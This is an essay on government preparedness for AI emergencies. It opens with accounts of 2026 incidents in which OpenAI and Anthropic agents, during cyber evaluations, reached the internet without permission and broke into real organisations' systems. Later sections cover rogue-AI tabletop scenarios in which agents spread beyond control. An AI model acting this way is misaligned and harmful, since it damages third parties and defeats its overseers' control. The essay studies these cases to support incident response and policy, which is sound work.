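According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the alert to the agents and decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face later detected an intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

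Under the one-hour rule above, OpenAI would have called for help on 27 June, 19 days before Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in records the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

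The third organisation involved was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

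| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known activity | About late May | January | 25 July |
| First alert or discovery | About late May; a security alert followed on 27 June | 24 July, then August for the January case | 28 July |
| Immediate response | Continued the evaluation after the June alert | Stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July | Ended all runs within an hour |
| What the outsiders had noticed | Hugging Face had begun containment before OpenAI made contact | Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing; the third was hard to reach | A software maintainer had rejected the malicious code |
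| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |

AISI responded fastest after its first alert. It had the evidence, the authority to act and control of the machines, so it did not have to persuade another organisation to do so. But the alert came three days after the activity began. It came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, though it is now adding one.

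### Who has to be told

Several governments have set deadlines for developers to report incidents.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident", defined in the same way | 72 hours |
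| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the riskiest models who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

None of the three American laws clearly covered the attack on Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not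 count.

OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but probably not all of them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the same definition applies there. The EU's five-day rule seems to fit the incident better, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incident.

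Arnold and Llerena point out that under the laws, a developer's duty to report applies only once it knows that a model was deceptive or that the risk had increased, yet officials often need a report to work this out. They would base the duty on signs that are easier to recognise, such as an unexpected event, an advanced ability in a dangerous field or a security failure. The developer could send a short notice while it dealt with the incident and a full report afterwards.

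California's emergency office replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That concern is fair, because officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But a model breaking into another company is rare and informative enough that it should be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make developers find incidents any sooner. Anthropic announced its first three incidents six days after finding them, within California's 15-day deadline, but the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Requiring developers to regularly search their test records for such incidents would probably have revealed it sooner than a stricter deadline would.

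The laws also place the duty to report incidents on developers, so an incident at an outside evaluator such as AISI could go unreported. AISI chose to publish its incident after telling GitHub, the platform its agents had used.

Reports have to go to someone who can act on them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that developers in California report to the state, not the public. The statute's text, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts these reports from public records law but provides for sharing them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. A plan should name the federal official who will receive them, because a state emergency office has few ways to deal with an AI system running in another state.

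### Who decides

Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict, with more senior people authorising more drastic steps. The last column gives an example of how a government might assign that authority.

| Class | Extent of the response | Who might authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, affecting one data centre at most | The operator's duty officer |
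| 1 | Significant restrictions on data centres, networks or autonomous robots | A minister, on the advice of a technical team |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power | The head of government, with very strong evidence |

Every person in the last column needs a deputy who can be reached at night. Gruetzemacher suggests that the people who control infrastructure might also need standing instructions in case they lose contact with everyone above them. Such instructions are sensible for isolating a data centre but much riskier for a Class 2 shutdown, because a false alarm during an ordinary telephone failure could cut off a country's electricity.

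The decision-maker also needs legal power, and the four governments compared here have quite different kinds.

China's Emergency Response Law and the system around it already assign responsibilities and let officials mobilise resources quickly. The authorities have used that system for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. They would still need people who could recognise an AI emergency and know which systems to stop.

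Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting energy supplies or communications. The need must be urgent and existing law inadequate. These powers are broad enough to cover a dangerous system in a British data centre, but not one abroad. AISI has the technical knowledge but is not a regulator. Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in March 2026 that governments should give institutes like AISI a formal role in crises. This would put expertise closer to ministers, though developers might become more guarded with an institute that could help shut them down.

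The European Union's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, and fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

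The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Either way, a process that takes more than four months to reach a formal investigation is too slow to stop an incident in progress, though it can punish and deter carelessness.

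The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. After the attack on Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, California's opened an investigation, and others asked the company to preserve documents. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success. These steps can help establish what happened. The federal AI emergency unit that Wasil and colleagues proposed would be more useful during an incident, because it would alert national security advisers and coordinate the departments.

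Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically when defined conditions are met. They would let a government obtain data quickly, restrict operations temporarily and open communication channels with other countries. Automatic activation makes sense for the power to demand data, since responding to a false alarm would take a company little more than a few hours' work. A person should decide whether to restrict operations, particularly if most alarms are likely to be false.

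### Containing the system

Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, planners can prepare circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall sharply. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

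If a system resisted, people would escalate step by step, from isolating a few machines to restricting networks. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because lifting it too early could undo their progress.

Responders may not know which kind of incident they face. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. After a more thorough assessment, it also found misalignment, because the models had behaved recklessly and shown bias in reasoning about whether the targets were real. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, so the incidents don't fit neatly into either of Gruetzemacher's categories. Anthropic needed weeks to reach that view even with all the transcripts, so a minister will not be able to classify an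 incident in an afternoon.

The first steps in a plan should therefore suit both cases: stopping the runs, isolating the machines, preserving the logs and restarting nothing. AISI did most of this within an hour. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete, which would give investigators time to decide what they are dealing with.

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system has already gained control of significant resources, so speed matters at this stage. A plan needs the night-time phone numbers of cloud providers and network operators, and a legal basis for asking them to act. Officials should also know in advance whether a provider will act on a phone call or wait for a court order.

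### Speaking to the public

One person should speak for the government, and the first statement should make only modest claims. Anthropic later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude had believed, and that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. OpenAI first announced that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but the public learned about the missed warnings five weeks later, from OpenAI's technical report.

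Both companies were right to speak before they were certain. If OpenAI had waited, Anthropic might never have looked for its own incidents. A spokesperson can say what investigators know, what they don't know yet and when the next update will come. OpenAI did part of this by adding dated updates to its announcement on 28 and 29 July.

People will also want an account from someone with less at stake. OpenAI let METR and the research group Redwood Research study the incident, but only the activity in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, so they could not settle whether the company should have stopped the evaluation in June. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees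 share confidential information.

Both arrangements depended on the company's consent. An emergency plan should name an investigator whose scope the company can't set, and the same should apply when the incident happens at a government body. AISI has said it intends to have METR review AISI's own case.

### When other governments need to know

An AI incident can cross a border before anyone has identified its source. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Officials investigating such an attack might reasonably suspect criminals or a foreign intelligence service. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

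Governments therefore need to agree in advance on criteria for involving one another. A simple set might look like this:

1. **Notify** another government if the system has entered computers in its country, or if it could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack.
2. **Ask for help** if the system is running on machines in that country, or if the evidence is there.
3. **Coordinate a shutdown** if containment in one country would leave active copies in another, or would cut off services that other countries depend on.

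The first threshold should be low, because an unnecessary warning does far less harm than a misunderstanding between nuclear powers could. The third should require evidence that the other government can check for itself. If that government refuses to act, the plan can do no more. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containing a system that has spread worldwide would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, but does not address the geopolitics.

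Chatham House favours emergency channels between leaders, like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It considers large consensus-based forums too slow for an emergency, though useful for agreeing on terms and limits beforehand. Allies that already share intelligence could form the first technical teams, with the international network of AI safety institutes as their base. This would be the easiest arrangement to set up, but it would leave out China, where many of the most capable open models come from, so a separate channel with Beijing would still be necessary.

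Sharing confidential reports takes preparation too. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries only under confidentiality agreements. Officials would lose time if they had to negotiate one during an incident.

### Agreements and laws drafted in advance

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political support come together. A crisis can quickly bring recognition of the problem and political support. Attention then moves on, and the companies or agencies that the proposal would burden have time to organise against it. A legislator who starts drafting after the crisis may not finish before the window closes.

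Events in 2026 matched the start of this pattern. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that legislators from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact on 4 September.

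Chatham House advises governments to keep draft agreements ready for an AI crisis. States would first agree on the scope, main obligations, technical terms and general approach to enforcement. They would leave some parts adaptable to the crisis and use existing bodies to monitor compliance where possible. They could postpone the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until they decided whether to bring the agreement into force. That makes drafting easier, but it means states would have to settle the most divisive questions during the crisis.

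Chatham House's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft had been ready for years before an agreement was politically possible. This is good evidence that a draft can be useful years after it is written, but the amendment was not a response to a sudden emergency. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a closer parallel. It opened for signature in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and its drafters could draw on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

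Some measures don't need a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. A national government could draft a regulation on isolating data centres and have lawyers check it before a crisis begins.

A draft prepared in advance can still be bad. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and some of its surveillance provisions resembled proposals that Congress had earlier declined to adopt. Publishing drafts before a crisis gives opponents a chance to find faults and makes it harder for an agency to slip in powers that have little to do with the emergency.

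### How emergency powers end

The usual safeguard against overreaction is an expiry date. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can make new regulations, but they must put those before Parliament too.

An expiry date can fail to limit emergency powers if the executive can renew them without the legislature's approval. A national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it, which doesn't require a vote in Congress. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. The Patriot Act's expiry dates did lead Congress to debate 16 provisions, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

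Time limits on emergency powers are harder to set for an AI crisis. Gruetzemacher advises keeping containment in place until people have verified that the threat is gone, which could take longer than 30 days. If the powers expire before then, the system might resume operating. But if they last until officials are certain, they might never end, because it is hard to prove that no hidden copy remains.

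The plan could allow short renewals, each requiring a vote and a published assessment by someone other than the agency that uses the powers. The evidence required could also increase with each renewal. Suspicion might be enough for the first week, while a third month would require specific evidence that the system was still active or could restart. The most disruptive measures should expire first, so that hospitals get their networks back while investigators keep the suspect machines switched off.

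Chatham House also wants courts to set limits on emergency powers and governments to be open about how they use them. A company ordered to shut down a data centre should be able to challenge the order within days, though the machines would stay off until the court decided. Compensating companies for mistaken orders would make them more willing to comply and give ministers a reason to check the evidence before signing.

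## Rehearsing decisions in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers and talk through an invented crisis. Doing so can expose gaps in an emergency plan that looked complete. They might discover that the only minister who can order a data centre to disconnect has no deputy, or that nobody answers the cloud company's emergency number after 6 p.m.

Emergency planners also run live exercises, in which people do their jobs in real time. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) report in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* that working under pressure has revealed errors that discussion missed. Live exercises take far more time and money, so a government with an untested AI plan should probably start with a tabletop exercise.

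### Designing an exercise

Organisers should start with one specific question about the plan, such as "Could we isolate a data centre on a Friday evening?" A question like "Are we ready for an AI crisis?" is too broad. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* recommends matching the evaluation to the purpose. For the data centre question, organisers would time how long the players took to issue a valid order, since asking whether they found the day useful would not answer it.

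Each player gets a card that describes a role, its responsibilities and any information that only that player has. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) advises players to read about their role before they read about the situation. Someone who works for a cloud company should play the cloud company, and should be free to refuse requests.

News then arrives at set times. Each piece should change what the players want or are able to do, and some should be ambiguous, as early reports usually are. Every round ends with a decision that somebody has to sign by a deadline. If the facilitator only asks for a discussion, the players may not notice that none of them had the power to act. Having everyone write down a choice before the discussion, as in the Delphi method, also helps keep the minister's opinion from deciding the outcome.

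A notetaker records what the players knew at each decision, what they chose, who claimed the authority to decide, and every question that nobody could answer. In the review, the players compare their early decisions with what they learned later. They should judge each decision by the evidence they had at the time, because a sensible decision can still turn out badly.

Every failure found in an exercise needs a deadline, a test of the fix, and an owner with the authority and money to make it. If nobody had the cloud company's night-time number, the owner might have a month to get it, and the organiser could then ring it at two in the morning.

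### A two-hour exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format that RAND uses for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. The exercise has two rounds of news. A facilitator leads the discussion, an expert explains the crisis and a notetaker keeps the record.

The outline below adapts that format to an invented case. The exercise needs ten players: a minister, an emergency director, a government lawyer, a technical adviser, a press officer, a diplomat, a hospital manager, a network operator, a cloud company's duty manager and an AI developer's head of security.

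| Minutes | News | What the players must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | None. The facilitator explains the purpose and hands out the roles | Read their cards and ask questions |
| 10–30 | It is Friday, 6 p.m. A cloud company has found AI agents on servers that someone rented with a stolen card. The model's developer cannot confirm that they have stopped | Decide whether this is an emergency and who is in charge |
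| 30–50 | A hospital group keeps its patient records in the same data centre. The minister has just boarded a six-hour flight | Sign an order to isolate the data centre, or refuse to, and name the legal power |
| 50–75 | It is Saturday, 9 a.m. The agents have appeared in another country, whose government suspects espionage. A newspaper has the story | Decide whom to call, and write a short public statement |
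| 75–95 | None | Review Friday's decision, then list what they would have wanted in place a month earlier |
| 95–120 | None | Pick the worst failures and give each one an owner, a deadline and a test |

The person playing the minister leaves the table at minute 30 so that the others find out whether anyone else can sign. The organisers should not decide beforehand that isolating the data centre is the right answer, because either choice could harm someone and the exercise tests whether the players can decide at all.

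A second run could change a single fact, such as by giving the emergency director written authority to sign. If the order then comes in five minutes instead of twenty, the government has some evidence that the change is worth making. RAND plans a similar change to its own scenario, giving future players a way to identify the attacker quickly.

### Where RAND's players got stuck

RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". Girven, who helps run the series, described its goal as "not prediction but preparedness" and counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours.

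Smith and colleagues report on four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, investigators confirmed that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

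The players could not settle on a response without knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, and that help would be hard to get if they were already mobilising against China.

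They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

All four groups also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could switch them off. They had no list of these systems, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad categories of critical infrastructure. In the second round, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that its response relied on.

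Some players wanted to ask civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that people could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The players did not resolve this, but they agreed that the government needed a plan for what to tell the public.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs, and its report describes common themes without counting how many players favoured each option. The results are therefore better evidence of what the government lacks than of what a real president would do.

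Later events support the players' concern about identifying the attacker. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Five days would be a long time for two nuclear powers to suspect each other of an attack like the one in the scenario.

In other RAND scenarios, players disagreed because they had different ideas about AI. One scenario begins with China announcing a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive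 response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 people about an AI-generated virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help in an ordinary pandemic.

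### When the government has backed the developer

RAND Europe tested a more awkward situation with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 players acted as cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset.

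The players could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they had to depend on what the developer told them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, which left the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer of little use.

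Officials concluded that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain more information from developers. A government could sign a contract that requires the developer to share its test results. It could also give a minister who had no part in promoting the company the power to restrict the model.

### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about a race to develop advanced AI over several years. Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, either openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

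*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, governments usually reacted to problems after they had appeared. Teams often stole research, and in quite a few games the second-place team attacked the leader. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, but they often broke these agreements.

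No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Some players paused development earlier, and their games often ended better.

The 43 games were not independent tests of the same choice. If they had been, a result of zero would be hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 7%. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in the documentation form for only 17 of the games. At least 39 games included experts in AI development or governance, or people training to work in those fields. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Most players came from Europe or North America, so the Chinese government's choices in the game are mainly Western guesses about China.

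The rules also shaped the results, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. This partly explains the finding that governments reacted too slowly. The players' refusal to delay deployment is more interesting because they had a clear alternative. But people may gamble more readily at the end of a game than they would with real lives at stake. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and suggest that other teams design and run their own games, which would show which results hold under different rules.

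### Whether choices in games match real ones

Researchers have tested how well role-play predicts real decisions, though not decisions about AI. In a method called simulated interaction, people act out a real dispute in the roles of the parties, and researchers compare the outcome with what the real parties did.

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared forecasts of decisions in eight conflicts. Role-play was right in 62% of 105 forecasts, game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, in 31% of 102, and students using their own judgement in 32% of 357. In an earlier comparison, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), game theorists did better than unaided judgement, but role-play was again the most accurate.

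*Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* reports similar results for five real situations. Of 143 role-play forecasts, 56% were correct, compared with 16% of 172 forecasts by experts using unaided judgement. These figures may not be independent of Green's, because five of his eight conflicts came from earlier research.

This is good evidence that acting out a conflict can reveal more than only thinking about it. But role-play was still wrong in 38% of Green's forecasts, so organisers shouldn't base a plan on one group's choices. The method works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. An AI crisis could involve several governments and companies, and an AI system whose aims nobody understands. A person playing that system would have to guess how it would act.

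Tabletop exercises can suggest how people might respond to a crisis, but even a perfect forecast of their response would not show how likely the crisis is. Every run of RAND's scenario included a rogue AI because RAND wrote one into the script. The same limit applies to the tabletop exercises, about 25 in all, that AI 2027 drew on.

### Whether practice improves a real response

The best evidence comes from medicine, and little of it concerns real emergencies. In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises to practise a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. The first was a tabletop exercise with 108 staff, and the second was a real-time simulation of an attack on the city's airport. Two months later, a suicide bomber at the Manchester Arena killed 22 people, and 116 others needed medical treatment.

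Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They described following the plan they had recently practised and helping colleagues who had missed the exercises. This evidence relies mainly on what staff said about their own performance, though Skryabina and colleagues call it strong and objective. Staff were also not randomly assigned to the exercises, and the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the tabletop exercise.

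*Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013), an observational study of hospitals, linked more frequent exercises to better performance. The number of recent training sessions that staff had attended showed no such link. The exercises may have improved performance, or well-run hospitals may simply hold more of them.

Controlled evidence is scarce. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 relevant studies, only one of them a randomised trial. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured what they learned, with some measuring both. Only two examined whether participants later behaved differently, and three examined results for the wider system.

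Tabletop exercises can raise participants' confidence without improving their knowledge. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 junior doctors spent two hours on lectures and a disaster scenario. Afterwards they were significantly more confident, but their scores on medical knowledge had not clearly improved, though the group was too small to rule out a real gain. A government that judges an exercise by how prepared its ministers feel could therefore end up with overconfident ministers. Running a premortem on the same plan would help counter this, because it tends to lower confidence.

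### How exercises go wrong

The easiest mistake is to write a script that lets the players succeed. If they order a shutdown and the facilitator announces that it worked, they never learn that the cloud company would have asked for a court order. The facilitator should ask who would phone the company, on what number and under which law. If nobody knows, the shutdown fails and the exercise continues from there. Organisers who wrote the emergency plan want it to succeed, so someone else should write the script.

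Senior people often send a deputy to these exercises, which is useful if the deputy would be in charge in a real crisis. Otherwise, the players can only guess what the minister would decide, and the minister doesn't learn how little information they would have in a crisis. Limiting the exercise to two hours makes it harder for ministers to say they don't have time. But a minister who attends can silence everyone else, and *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites earlier research that lists hierarchy and unequal power among the obstacles to good exercises. It helps to have players write down their choices privately, and to have the facilitator ask the most junior player to speak first.

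The most damaging failure comes after the exercise, when officials record the lessons and do nothing about them. Skryabina and colleagues point out that health exercises and real disasters keep producing the same lessons, which suggests that organisations often don't apply them. When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had not acted on all the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, its 2016 flu exercise.

Officials may also fix only the detail that went wrong. If the players couldn't reach one cloud company, somebody adds its number to the plan, and the next exercise fails because a network operator's number is missing. Officials should also ask why nobody was responsible for keeping the contact list up to date. The next exercise should begin with the list of failures from the previous one, and the person responsible for fixing each failure should have to show the players that the fix works.

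## Keeping the political response from splitting along party lines

Even a well-rehearsed plan needs legislators to fund it and the public to follow it in a crisis. It can lose the support of both if people come to see it as one party's project. Partisan polarisation means that opinions on an issue divide along party lines, so a person's party predicts their position. People can disagree fiercely about AI without polarising in this way, as long as each side includes people from both parties.

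### How a new issue becomes partisan

Few people have time to study a new issue, so many take cues from politicians they already trust. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students welfare proposals and told them which party supported each one. Liberal students backed a harsh proposal if they thought Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed a generous one if they thought Republicans did. The students generally believed they had judged the proposals on their merits.

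A new issue can also become attached to an old one. Political scientists say a party owns an issue if voters generally trust it more than its rivals to handle that issue. In the United States, Democrats have long owned the environment and Republicans national defence. An argument about how much water data centres use will therefore tend to suit Democrats, and one about staying ahead of China will tend to suit Republicans.

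Parties that agree about a danger may still split over whether a government agency should deal with it. They may also split if only civil rights groups speak for a bill and only business groups speak against it, because legislators can then easily guess which side their party will take.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, set out four triggers of polarization: competing definitions of the problem, the policy tools on offer, the people who take part, and the established policy area the issue becomes part of. They surveyed American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

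Democratic and Republican legislators in the survey agreed more about AI's risks and the urgency of regulation than about what form it should take. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

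Only 129 legislators replied, about 2% of those invited, and roughly 43 of the respondents were Democrats. A sample this small could easily miss a real 15-point gap between the parties, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they agreed.

The four case studies, one of which follows Illinois through two votes, give a better idea of how the triggers work.

| Law | What it did | Vote |
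|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell job applicants, and get their consent, if AI would review their video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that use AI report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
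| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Some Republicans supported it |

In Idaho, the bill's supporters first argued that the software could discriminate by race. Opponents denied this or called it a theoretical problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasised that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

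The two Colorado bills attracted different witnesses. Insurers and chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill, 12 civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the 2022 bill's restrictions on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them. The 2022 bill also covered schools, which made the debate less like the familiar one about crime.

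Early AI bills could avoid the triggers of partisan division because AI did not yet belong to an established policy area. Sponsors could attach a bill to whichever policy area was least divided, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". AI developers had not yet organised their lobbying, and some older industries wanted regulation because AI threatened their business.

These conditions were temporary, and Jacobson and colleagues already saw them fading. They studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe how party conflict blocks bills. Idaho's unanimous vote is limited evidence of agreement between the parties because Republicans dominated the legislature.

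### COVID-19 as a warning

The American response to COVID-19 shows how quickly a shared danger can divide the parties. In mid-March 2020, Pew Research Center found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to the health of the US population. By July the figures were 85% and 46%, so the gap had grown from 26 points to 39. Geography may explain some of the early gap, since the first large outbreaks hit Democratic cities. But the gap widened even as the virus spread through Florida, Texas and Arizona.

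Covid vaccination also split along party lines, although a Republican administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development. By autumn 2021, about 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans told KFF, a health research organisation, that they had received at least one dose.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) compared deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida during the Covid-19 pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Republican and Democratic voters had similar excess death rates until all adults could get a vaccine, after which the Republican rate was 43% higher. The researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, so they could not prove that vaccination explained the difference, but the gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates.

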